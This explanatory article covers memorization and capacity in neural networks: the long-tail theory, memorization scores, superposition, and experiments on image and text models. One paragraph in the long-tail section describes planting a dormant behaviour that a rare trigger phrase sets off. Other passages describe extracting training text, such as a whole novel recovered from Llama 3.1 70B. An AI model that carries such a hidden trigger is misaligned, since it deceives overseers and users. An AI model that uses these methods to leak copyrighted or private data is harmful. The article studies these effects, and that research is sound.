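# How neural networks allocate capacity to rare inputs and memorized examples

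## What are rare inputs, memorization and capacity?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using data in which a few kinds of input usually appear very often and a great many appear once or not at all. How a network handles the rare inputs, and how much of its limited capacity it uses for them, affects its accuracy, whether outsiders can recover private or copyrighted material from it, and whether testers can find out everything it might do. Researchers discuss these issues in terms of memorization and capacity, but both words have several meanings, so two findings that seem to conflict may concern different ones.

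### How a network learns

Training starts from random weights and a collection of examples. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label, such as "bird". For a language model, it is a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from those before it. A loss function turns the network's errors into a single number. For each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

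General rules and particular cases both enter the network this way, as weight changes that reduce the loss, but the network learns general rules faster. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains that a pattern shared by many examples gets frequent, consistent updates, while a peculiarity of one example gets an update only when that example appears again. The essay uses penguins as an example because they differ from other birds in many ways. A network that changed its general pattern for birds to fit penguins might do worse on other birds, so learning penguins separately can preserve the general pattern.

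The weights connect layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example "is written in French". The further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. The direction may align with a single neuron or combine many neurons.

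Researchers first hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but some neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field then turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a small number of active features. That choice is now disputed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable. A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined how neurons affect a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

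### The long tail

In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The second item is half as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses the case of 50,000 kinds of item and a sample of 50,000 draws. With one draw per kind on average, one might expect to meet most kinds. The expected counts are quite different:

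| Times a kind appears in the sample | Number of kinds | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Never | about 37,300 | none |
| Once | about 8,500 | 17% |
| Twice or more | about 4,200 | 83% |

The most common kind of input accounts for almost 9 percent of the draws. About 45,600 other kinds each have an expected count below one, but together they make up about 21 percent of the distribution, so someone who ignored them all would be wrong about a fifth of the time. These kinds, each rare but common as a group, form the long tail.

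A class with many examples can also contain a long tail. In Feldman's example, pictures of birds include many species, shown in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A subpopulation is a group of similar examples within a class, and a singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. Subpopulations need not match categories that a person would name, because which examples count as similar depends on the learning algorithm's representation, which may be quite low-level.

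Some rare examples are not worth learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rare classes from two kinds of unusual example within a class: valid but atypical examples, such as a lobster against a cluttered background, and noise, such as a crab labelled "lobster". A learner that sees only one picture of either kind may be unable to distinguish them.

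A developer or an attacker can choose a rare phrase and train a model to behave normally except when that phrase appears in the prompt. A dormant behaviour is one that a model has learned but shows only on rare inputs, and its trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. Both terms also apply when nobody planted the behaviour on purpose.

### Three meanings of memorization

By Feldman's definition, a network has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to do so after training on the same dataset without that example. For instance, a network might label a photograph of a bird from below as "aeroplane" unless that photograph, the only such view in the dataset, was included in training. Random labels are the purest case because no rule can predict them. Feldman cites experiments in which networks reached over 90 percent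 training accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with all its labels replaced by random ones.

Memorization is different from overfitting, in which a network gets worse on new data as it fits its training data more closely. *SoK*, a review of definitions by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), treats the two as separate, partly because memorizing particular examples can improve performance on new ones.

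Verbatim memorization means a model can reproduce a stretch of its training text word for word. In the usual test, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls "discoverable memorization", the tester supplies the beginning of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated the whole 304-page book with a 99.2 percent match. Most of the discrepancies were formatting or American spelling. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and the model wrote a plausible opening of its own instead.

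Recovering training data from a model's outputs in this way is called extraction. Extraction can reveal memorization, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt.

The third meaning is the number of bits of information about its training data that a model holds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure this by compression. If a model gives a sequence probability p, a standard coding scheme can use the model to encode the sequence in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. For example, a random string of 100 binary digits in the training set takes 100 bits to write down without the model. If the trained model gives the string a probability of 2⁻³⁰, then 30 bits are enough, and the model holds the other 70.

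For ordinary text, some of the saving comes from general knowledge such as grammar. Morris and colleagues therefore count only what the model saves beyond the savings of a larger reference model with much broader training. They give the example of a training text that contains a request for the value of 2 to the power of 100, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic could complete this text without having stored anything about it.

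The three meanings can apply separately because they involve very different amounts of information. A label chosen from V possibilities carries at most log₂ V bits, the upper limit used in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). That is about 3.3 bits for ten classes and 10 bits for a thousand. An uncompressed colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits. A network can therefore memorize a picture's label, and enough about the picture to recognize it, while storing almost none of the information needed to redraw it.

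But it may hold much more than that minimum. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) constructs tasks in which any sufficiently accurate learner must encode almost all the information in many of its singletons, including irrelevant details. Even this result does not show that an attacker with realistic computing power could recover the examples.

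A model can likewise hold information about a text without being able to reproduce it in practice. In the example above, the model holds 70 of the string's 100 bits, but sampling from it would produce the string only about once in a billion attempts. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found more extreme cases in real books. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to book passages with those it gave to similar text from outside its training data. For some books, a probability above roughly 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage was too high to be explained by general predictability. No one could sample often enough to see a passage with a probability near that threshold.

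A model can also repeat text it has not memorized. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will usually comply, and Cooper and colleagues found that it does so equally often whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so its success is not evidence of memorization. Models can also know facts without having memorized their sources. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn facts without memorizing any document that contains them. The failed attempt to reproduce *Sandman Slim* looks like an example, because the invented opening named the book's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

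### Three meanings of capacity

Storage capacity is the number of bits about its training data that a model's weights can hold. To estimate it, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on ever larger sets of random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn, until the total number of memorized bits stopped growing. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storage capacity is measured for the whole network and does not show where any item is stored. One generally cannot point to the weights that make up a particular item in a trained model, whereas, as Lemley and Cooper observe, one can point to the ones and zeros that make up a file on a disk.

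A second kind of room is in the activations. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has space for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has one dimension's worth of space to itself. Its feature capacity is then 1. Feature capacity falls towards 0 as other features crowd the same space, and a feature that the network ignores has none. Representing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition. The price is interference: reading off one feature also picks up some of the others. (The word covers tasks that disturb each other through shared weights as well.)

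Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which a single number represents two features. One feature raises the number by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The sign shows which feature is present, and the scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in one input out of 10,000. Each feature has a feature capacity of one half, and because both are rare, sharing the number rarely causes errors.

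The word can also refer to parts of the network, such as neurons or weight directions that matter for only a few inputs. A weight direction is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. Li and colleagues describe work by You and co-workers, who traced the memorization of minority-group examples to a small set of "critical neurons". Pruning those neurons improved test accuracy on the minority groups and hardly affected the majority. Researchers usually study weight directions by measuring loss curvature, which is how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Li and colleagues also cite a proposal that memorized examples sit where the loss curves sharply.

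The number of neurons that count as "used" on a given input depends on how much error is tolerated. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep on each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, although the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold. Most neurons are therefore dispensable on any one token, but these figures cannot show whether some of them exist to handle a few rare inputs.

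### Dedicated and shared

Capacity is dedicated to a feature or an example when nothing else uses it, and shared when other things do. Most real cases fall between the two. For example, a feature with a capacity of 0.9 has nearly all of a dimension to itself, and a neuron may be active mainly on one kind of input.

A network can also give each feature its own dimension while sharing neurons between features. Another example from Shi and colleagues has two features and two neurons. If each feature lies along one neuron, both the neurons and the dimensions are dedicated. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so each feature keeps a full dimension. Someone who looked only at the neurons would still call the features tangled.

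Similarly, information can be specific to one example without being stored in weights used only for that example. The 70 bits that a model holds about one random string are useless for anything else, but they may consist of tiny adjustments to thousands of weights that the model also uses for everyday inputs.

The opposite of the rotated pair is also possible. In a language model, neurons add their outputs to a shared list of numbers that later layers read. Suppose a neuron is active only on one rare feature but writes in a direction that overlaps with those of common features. Switching it off would remove its contribution to the rare feature without affecting other inputs, but reading the rare feature from the list would still pick up interference from the common ones.

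## Why would an accurate learner have to memorize examples it saw only once?

Feldman argues that rare kinds of input make up so much of natural data that a learner loses accuracy if it doesn't memorize them. This is meant to explain why image classifiers typically get 95 to 100 percent of their training examples right even when they get only 50 to 80 percent of new ones right. They could not do that without also fitting outliers and labelling mistakes. On the classical view of learning, fitting these is rarely worth the extra complexity, because training should balance how well a model fits its data against how complicated the model is.

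### The price of a singleton

The theory starts from a simple model with N kinds of input, each with one correct label, and no notion of similarity between kinds. Each kind's frequency is set by drawing a value at random from a list, then rescaling all the drawn values so that they add up to one. The learner may know the list, but not which value was drawn for each kind. Labels are chosen separately at random, so a label carries no information about how common its kind is. The learner receives n labelled examples and is scored on its error on new inputs, averaged over all these random choices.

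For singletons, Feldman's theorem is:

error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

The optimal error is the lowest that any learner could reach with n examples. It is above zero, because some kinds never turn up in the sample. The quantity τ₁ is the price of each singleton that the learner does not fit:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over the frequencies it might have. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, since the hit can come in any of n places and the other n − 1 draws must miss. The denominator is the average of this probability without the factor n, which cancels with the same factor in the numerator. The numerator has one more factor of α, for the chance that the next input is of the same kind. So τ₁ is the probability that the next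 input belongs to a particular kind, given that this kind appeared exactly once in training.

A learner that gets a singleton wrong will be wrong again whenever that kind comes up, which happens with probability τ₁, and these losses add up over the singletons. These errors don't improve accuracy elsewhere, because in this model fitting one kind doesn't reduce accuracy on the others. The best learner therefore memorizes every label it has seen and predicts the most probable label for everything else.

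Getting a singleton right is not yet memorizing it, since the learner might have worked out the label from other data. Feldman scores label memorization as follows, for a learning algorithm A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If a network labels a photograph correctly in 98 of 100 training runs that include it and in 15 of 100 that leave it out, the score is 0.83. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The average score is almost exactly the gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new data. A classifier with 100 percent accuracy on the training set and 75 percent on new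 data has an average score of about 0.25, so a large gap means a good deal of memorization.

The definition also implies that a learner's chance of getting a training example wrong equals its chance of getting it wrong without having trained on it, minus the memorization score. So when the rest of the data leaves an example's label hard to guess, the learner can fit the example only by memorizing it.

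### One example cannot show how rare its kind is

Not every singleton is worth memorizing. Feldman considers a population in which kinds of input have only two frequencies. For a sample of 1,000, this means 500 kinds that each make up one input in 1,000, and 500,000 kinds that each make up one in a million, so each group supplies half of all inputs. The sample will contain about 684 singletons, roughly 184 from the more common group and 500 from the rarer one.

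Memorizing the 184 gives the right answer on about 18 percent of future inputs, compared with about 0.05 percent for the 500. A learner that knew each kind's frequency would skip the 500 and lose almost no accuracy. But each of the 684 kinds has appeared exactly once, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the two groups, so any learner that skips singletons to avoid the worthless ones will also skip valuable ones. By Feldman's calculation, a learner that knows only the list of frequencies, not which kind has which frequency, and fits only half of the dataset has an error rate more than 13 percentage points above the optimum.

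The theory's central claim is that an accurate learner memorizes outliers that will never help it because it cannot tell them from atypical examples that will. This inability also explains the mismatch with classical theory. The standard guarantees about performance on new data have to hold for any set of frequencies, including one where every singleton is an outlier and memorizing it gains nothing. Someone who used those guarantees to decide how many labels a model should memorize would therefore choose to memorize no singletons.

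### The Zipf sample, worked through

In the earlier Zipf sample, with N = n = 50,000 and about 17 percent singletons, Feldman puts τ₁ at about 0.47/n, so a kind seen once makes up, on average, about one in 106,000 future inputs. The rarest kind has a frequency of only about 0.09/n, so memorizing an average singleton helps with about five times as many future inputs as memorizing the rarest one.

Multiplying 0.47/n by 0.17n gives a total loss of 8 percent, which assumes that the learner gets every singleton wrong. Feldman reports about 7 percent for a task with ten classes, because a learner can sometimes guess the label of a singleton it has not memorized. With ten equally likely labels, it guesses wrong nine times in ten, and 0.9 × 8 is 7.2. With two classes, it guesses wrong half the time, so the loss falls to the 4 percent that Feldman gives for that case.

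In the ten-class task, even the best learner misclassifies about 15 percent of inputs, because some kinds of input never appeared in the sample. A learner that doesn't memorize the examples it saw only once misclassifies about 22 percent.

Limiting memorization can reduce accuracy more for groups with fewer examples. Feldman calculates the effect of capping the memorization score at 0.5 in a task with ten classes and 5,000 kinds. A group with 50,000 examples loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a group with 10,000 loses 3.5. In a dataset that mixes two such groups, the same cap lowers the smaller group's accuracy by more than twice as much.

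Differential privacy guarantees that no single training example can change the trained model's behaviour by much, so it automatically imposes a cap of this sort. The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is to limit each example's influence on the weights and add noise. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) analyses that method mathematically and finds that it suppresses memorization and particularly harms accuracy on long-tailed data.

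### Wrong labels, and inputs that never repeat

The argument still holds when some labels are wrong, although the basic model assumes that all are correct. A learner with only one example of a kind has no second label to check the first against. If that label is more likely to be correct than any other, the learner does best to predict it. Not doing so increases its expected error by τ₁ times the difference between the probability that the given label is correct and the probability that the next most likely label is correct.

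Suppose someone replaces half the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones, and nothing else in the data hints at a singleton's class. A random replacement is correct one time in ten, so the given label is correct with probability 0.55 and each of the other nine with probability 0.05, a margin of 0.5. Failing to memorize a singleton's label now adds half as much expected error as it would with clean labels, but the best learner still memorizes these labels, including the 45 percent that are wrong. In a large subpopulation, neighbouring examples reveal the correct label, so memorizing a wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

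Photographs pose a different difficulty because the same one almost never appears twice. Changing any trained classifier's answers on only its training photographs would have no noticeable effect on its accuracy on new ones. Memorizing a photograph's label therefore improves accuracy only if it changes what the model predicts for similar photographs.

Feldman formalizes this as a condition called coupling, which requires that the model's predictions on a singleton differ in probability by at most 1 − λ₁ from its predictions on a random member of the same subpopulation. The added error from each unfitted singleton then becomes λ₁τ₁. Whatever the model learns about the example carries over to the whole subpopulation when λ₁ is 1, but the theorem gives no reason to memorize anything when λ₁ is 0.

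A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, has a λ₁ of 1 as long as the subpopulations are far enough apart. Feldman also proves strong coupling for some linear classifiers when the data has very many dimensions and the subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. There is no such proof for deep networks. The argument for them relies on later experiments with image datasets and on the fact that a deep network's last hidden layer is known to behave in some ways like both of these simpler methods.

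### Storing the example as well as its label

A label takes only a few bits to store, but to apply it to later members of the subpopulation, a learner must also recognize them, which can take far more. Brown and colleagues study tasks with n training examples of d bits each. In these tasks, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must produce a model that holds on the order of nd bits of information about its training set, which is a constant fraction of all the data.

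To show that most of this is irrelevant, they measure I(X; M | P), the information that the model M gives about the sample X to an observer who already knows the true data distribution P. This observer has nothing useful left to learn about the task, so any information the model still gives must be noise or incidental detail of the particular examples.

One task from Brown and colleagues shows how this situation arises. The learner sees labelled strings of d bits and has to assign new ones to the right cluster. All strings in a cluster share the same values at a small set of fixed positions, and fair coin flips determine the other bits. With 1,000 clusters, one training string from each, and 10,000 bits per string, their formula gives each cluster about 350 fixed positions. A new string matches the training string from its own cluster at those 350 positions and, by chance, at about half of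 the rest, for a total of about 5,175. It matches a training string from any other cluster at about 5,000 positions.

That margin is thin and spread over the whole string. The learner cannot tell from one string which 350 positions matter, so it cannot keep only those. It has to store a large part of the string, most of it random, or it will confuse the right cluster with one of the 999 others.

Their other task is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and with some bits corrupted. Given a new beginning, the learner must predict the next bit. Since the new beginning may end at any position, the learner needs every bit it has seen, and it has no way to identify the corrupted ones. Brown and colleagues prove that, as a learner's error on this task approaches the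 optimum, its model must hold nearly all the information in the singletons. For the cluster task, they prove only that the model must hold a constant fraction of that information, and they conjecture that it must hold nearly all of it.

The proofs treat the trained model as a message between two players. Alice, who holds the training examples, sends it to Bob, who must use it to answer a question about a new input. Because the proofs set a lower limit on the information in the message, they apply to any learning algorithm and any form of model. Brown and colleagues also attacked logistic regression models and small neural networks that they had trained on artificial cluster data. By querying these models, they recovered an average of more than 97 percent of the bits of the singletons. These experiments don't show how much text can be recovered from real language models.

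The learner must store so much because it has too little data. If it knew the true distribution in advance, it could ignore its training examples. With about log d examples from each cluster, it could use a far smaller model, because any position that varies between a cluster's examples cannot be one of that cluster's fixed positions. The proofs also assume that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption.

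### How the burden falls with more examples

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, work out how quickly extra examples reduce how much a learner must store. They begin with a single cluster. The learner gets n examples from it (n now counts only this cluster's examples) and must tell new members from background inputs. In their simplest case, the background is a cloud of random points around the origin of a d-dimensional space, and the cluster is a similar cloud around another centre. The two centres are just far enough apart for the learner to do this with one example.

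Two members of the same cluster are only weakly correlated, so anything the learner computes from its training examples carries at most a small fraction, ρ, as much information about a new member as about the examples themselves. This is the strong data processing inequality of the title. Classifying the new member accurately takes a fixed amount of information about it, so the model must contain at least 1/ρ times that amount about the training examples. With one example, ρ is of order 1/d, so the model needs on the order of d bits. With n examples, some of the random variation averages out, ρ rises to order n/d, and the requirement falls to order d/n. These figures exclude information about the cluster's true centre, which is legitimate learning.

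A simple learner comes close to this limit by averaging its n examples and keeping only about d/n of the coordinates. When n is at most about √d, no method can be accurate while keeping less, apart from logarithmic factors.

The requirement can fall much faster. For the clusters of coin flips that Brown and colleagues devised, Feldman and colleagues find that it falls as d/2²ⁿ, so each further example divides it by four. Going from one example to five cuts it to 1/256, compared with a fifth in the cloud task. The drop is steeper because a single disagreement between two examples rules out a position. Each new example eliminates about half of the remaining useless positions, so a larger share of those left are useful and the learner needs fewer of them. In the cloud task, every coordinate is slightly informative, and only averaging helps.

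They then return to data with many clusters, where the total requirement is roughly the sum over the clusters. Suppose there are k equally common clusters. When the sample grows from about k examples to about k log k, singletons almost disappear, and so does the limit that Brown and colleagues proved. But a typical cluster now has around log k examples, and in the cloud task each such cluster still requires about d/log k bits. The number of bits required per cluster falls gradually as its examples increase, with no sudden drop between one example and two, and the rate depends on the task.

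### Combining features seen once

In the theory so far, a memorized example helps only with future members of its own subpopulation. It could help more if the network can combine what it has memorized. A thousand rare features make 499,500 possible pairs, most of which will never occur in the training data.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that memorizing rare examples can help a linear model predict outputs for new inputs that combine their features. Each input contains a few features, some common and most rare, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. There are many more features than training examples. Among the solutions that fit the data best, the learner takes the one with the smallest weights. When a test input combines t rare features, each of which appeared exactly once in training,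 the expected squared error is at most about t times the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor.

The proof relies on most training examples containing at most one rare feature. Examples with no rare features determine the weights of the common features. The weight of a rare feature can then be found by subtraction from an example where it is the only rare feature. For instance, if the common features contribute 3 and the output is 5, the rare feature contributes 2. The guarantees of small error therefore assume a tail thinner than Zipf's, in which the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls faster than 1/i, or faster than 1/i² when there is noise. In simulations, errors were higher at 1/i, where rare features appear together more often and are harder to separate.

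Zhou and colleagues also tried small neural networks on a task that needs this kind of combination. Each input was a set of three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to predict their sum. The training data also included ten characters from other alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and appearing exactly once. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. The researchers trained a second set of networks with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to prevent memorization.

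| How the network handled the three images | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, then added the three outputs | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separately, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that processed each image separately could combine two characters they had seen once each, and they were much better at this when nothing discouraged memorization. The network that mixed the images from the start failed either way, although its training loss was also close to zero. Memorizing the characters is therefore not enough without an architecture that keeps them separate.

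The experiment tested the network on the same character images used in training, so it measured recombination rather than recognition of new drawings. Weight decay also affects more in a network than its memory for ten images. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can hurt composition when a rare feature is mislabeled or appears with something else only by coincidence.

### Where the argument applies

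Everything above applies only to labels that the learner cannot guess from the rest of the data. If a network's general features are good enough to classify the dataset's only penguin as a bird, it can fit that photograph with a memorization score near zero. Feldman allows that a label may be hard to guess either because the data leave it open or because the algorithm has no practical way of finding a simple rule that exists. In the second case, a better learner would have less to memorize, so the theory does not set one amount of memorization for every method.

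In an earlier experiment, Arpit and co-workers found that certain ways of restraining a network made it worse at fitting random labels but barely affected its accuracy on real ones, which seemed to show that memorization was unnecessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of the restrained networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78 percent accuracy on test data, so they were still memorizing a great deal. Only two methods left a little of the training data unfitted, and they were also the only two for which test accuracy clearly fell as the network became worse at fitting random labels. This is a fair answer, though two methods are not much evidence.

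For memorization to help, much of the tail's weight must also lie around a frequency of 1/n. Suppose the more common half of the two-frequency population consisted of only 50 kinds, each making up one input in 100 and so appearing about ten times in the sample of 1,000. There would still be about 500 singletons, nearly all from one-in-a-million kinds, but ignoring them all would raise the error rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. A large number of singletons therefore doesn't prove that memorizing them is useful. Real image data does seem to have some of the required weight. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network prevented from memorizing failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while the effect on larger classes was mixed.

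The theorems concern learners that come close to the best possible accuracy, but they do not show that gradient descent favors such solutions. Feldman suggests that people who develop training methods keep the ones that score best on natural data, and that on long-tailed data these tend to be methods that memorize.

How much memorization is unavoidable also depends on what one counts. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) reviews these lower bounds and concludes that memorization can be unavoidable for some kinds of learner or output but can be avoided after a suitable randomized compression of the trained model.

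The results constrain how much information a model must contain, but not how the model stores it. Both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier can memorize singletons in Feldman's sense, although the first stores each training example separately and the second can add them all into a single set of weights.

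## Do real networks benefit from memorizing rare examples?

Memorizing rare examples improves networks' accuracy on standard image benchmarks by a few percentage points. The main evidence comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), which tested the long-tail theory on three labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes).

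### Measuring memorization with a few thousand networks

The memorization score compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it. Computing it directly would mean deleting each image in turn and retraining many times, because each run gives only a right or wrong answer. Estimating a probability to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs, so scoring 50,000 images would take about 5 million runs.

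Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the data, so every network provides evidence about every image, whether or not the image was in its training set. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks, about 1,400 of them with any given image and about 600 without it. The image's estimated score is the share of the 1,400 that label it correctly minus the share of the 600 that do. By their error bound, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most about 0.05. For MNIST and CIFAR-100 they used 4,000 networks.

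The method measures something slightly different from the original definition. If an image has only one close match in the dataset, that match is missing from 30 percent of the subsets, so the image may score higher than it would with all the data present.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100 that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the images, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on the random subsets. They found 38 images with scores above 0.25 this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so leaving one out of the last layer's training removed almost none of its influence. They conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer.

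### Removing the memorized images

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random 32 percent were removed.

The difference of 0.8 points is about 400 of the 50,000 test images. It probably understates the value of the useful memorized images, because the random set also contains about a third of them and the memorized set includes mislabelled pictures that are of no use to a network. Li and colleagues criticize work on the long-tail theory for mixing atypical examples with noise in this way.

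But on its own, this result is weak support for the theory, because the experiment removes whole images, and an image can help a network even if the network doesn't memorize its label. An unusual photograph of a bobsled might improve the network's general features for bobsleds. Hard examples could simply be more informative than easy ones, which would produce the same 0.8 points.

The theory also predicts that a memorized image will help mainly with the few test images of its own rare kind. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. The training image had to have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

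| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs, as one would expect of a dataset with thousands of examples per digit and little variety among them.

For CIFAR-100, they then removed all the training images in the pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and trained new networks. Test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. On the 888 paired test images, accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. If the removed images had improved the network's general features, the loss should have been spread over many more test images. This concentrated loss is much better evidence for the theory than the 0.8 points on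 ImageNet.

Some of the benefit comes from how the datasets were collected. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80 percent of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike but came from different sets of photographs.

The pairs don't test the theory's claim that a learner has to memorize useless examples because it can't tell them from useful ones. At most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorized CIFAR-100 images clearly helped with any test image. The theory predicts a low proportion, but we would also expect one if most memorization were waste. Feldman and Zhang identified the useful images by looking at the test set, which a learner cannot do, and did not try to identify them from the training data alone.

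### Keeping the images but discouraging memorization

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes a way to reduce memorization without removing any data. The researchers gave every training image an extra random label and added a second output layer to predict it. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, this layer got about 70 percent right, so the network's features must have contained a lot of detail about individual images. The researchers then penalized the rest of the network whenever the extra layer predicted a random label correctly.

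With this penalty, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5 percent, while CIFAR-100 accuracy fell. The gain on ImageNet disappeared when the network trained on only a small part of the dataset. The proposed explanation is that a network discouraged from memorizing has to rely on what the images of a class have in common. Those common features are real when there are many images but may be accidents of the sample when there are few. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty stops a network from learning classes with fewer than 80 images. Duplicates also matter, since the penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without test images that duplicate training ones.

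The two experiments measure memorization differently, which may explain why the ImageNet gain seems to conflict with Feldman and Zhang's result. Across CIFAR-100 images, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.08. The researchers argue that Feldman's score measures generalization rather than memorization, because it depends on whether the rest of the data is enough to predict a label. Two similar images that differ from everything else would both get low scores, even if the network had memorized both.

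That is a good reason not to use the score to measure how much a network stores. But the long-tail theory depends on whether the other data can predict the label. A network may be able to store less detail about its training images in general and still memorize the labels that help. The penalty also moved some memorization into earlier layers instead of removing it, and penalizing every layer did not improve accuracy.

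### Evidence from text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. On all three, removing the most memorized examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The memorized examples were also atypical. In the most memorized tenth of the negative review sentences, 36 percent of the phrases were positive on average, compared with 23 percent across all negative review sentences.

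Zheng and Jiang avoided retraining by using influence functions, which estimate from one trained model how its predictions would change if an example counted slightly less. Usynin and colleagues prefer retraining because several studies found that, for deep networks, these estimates correlate poorly with the effect of leaving an example out of training. Zheng and Jiang's removal results suggest that their ranking of examples was still informative.

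In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the retraining method to models that generate text. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A document's score was the share of its tokens that models predicted correctly after training on it, minus the share for models not trained on it. Text in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages scored highest, followed by news reports of particular events. Documents made from a common template scored low, as did some of the hardest texts, which the models failed to learn even when trained on them.

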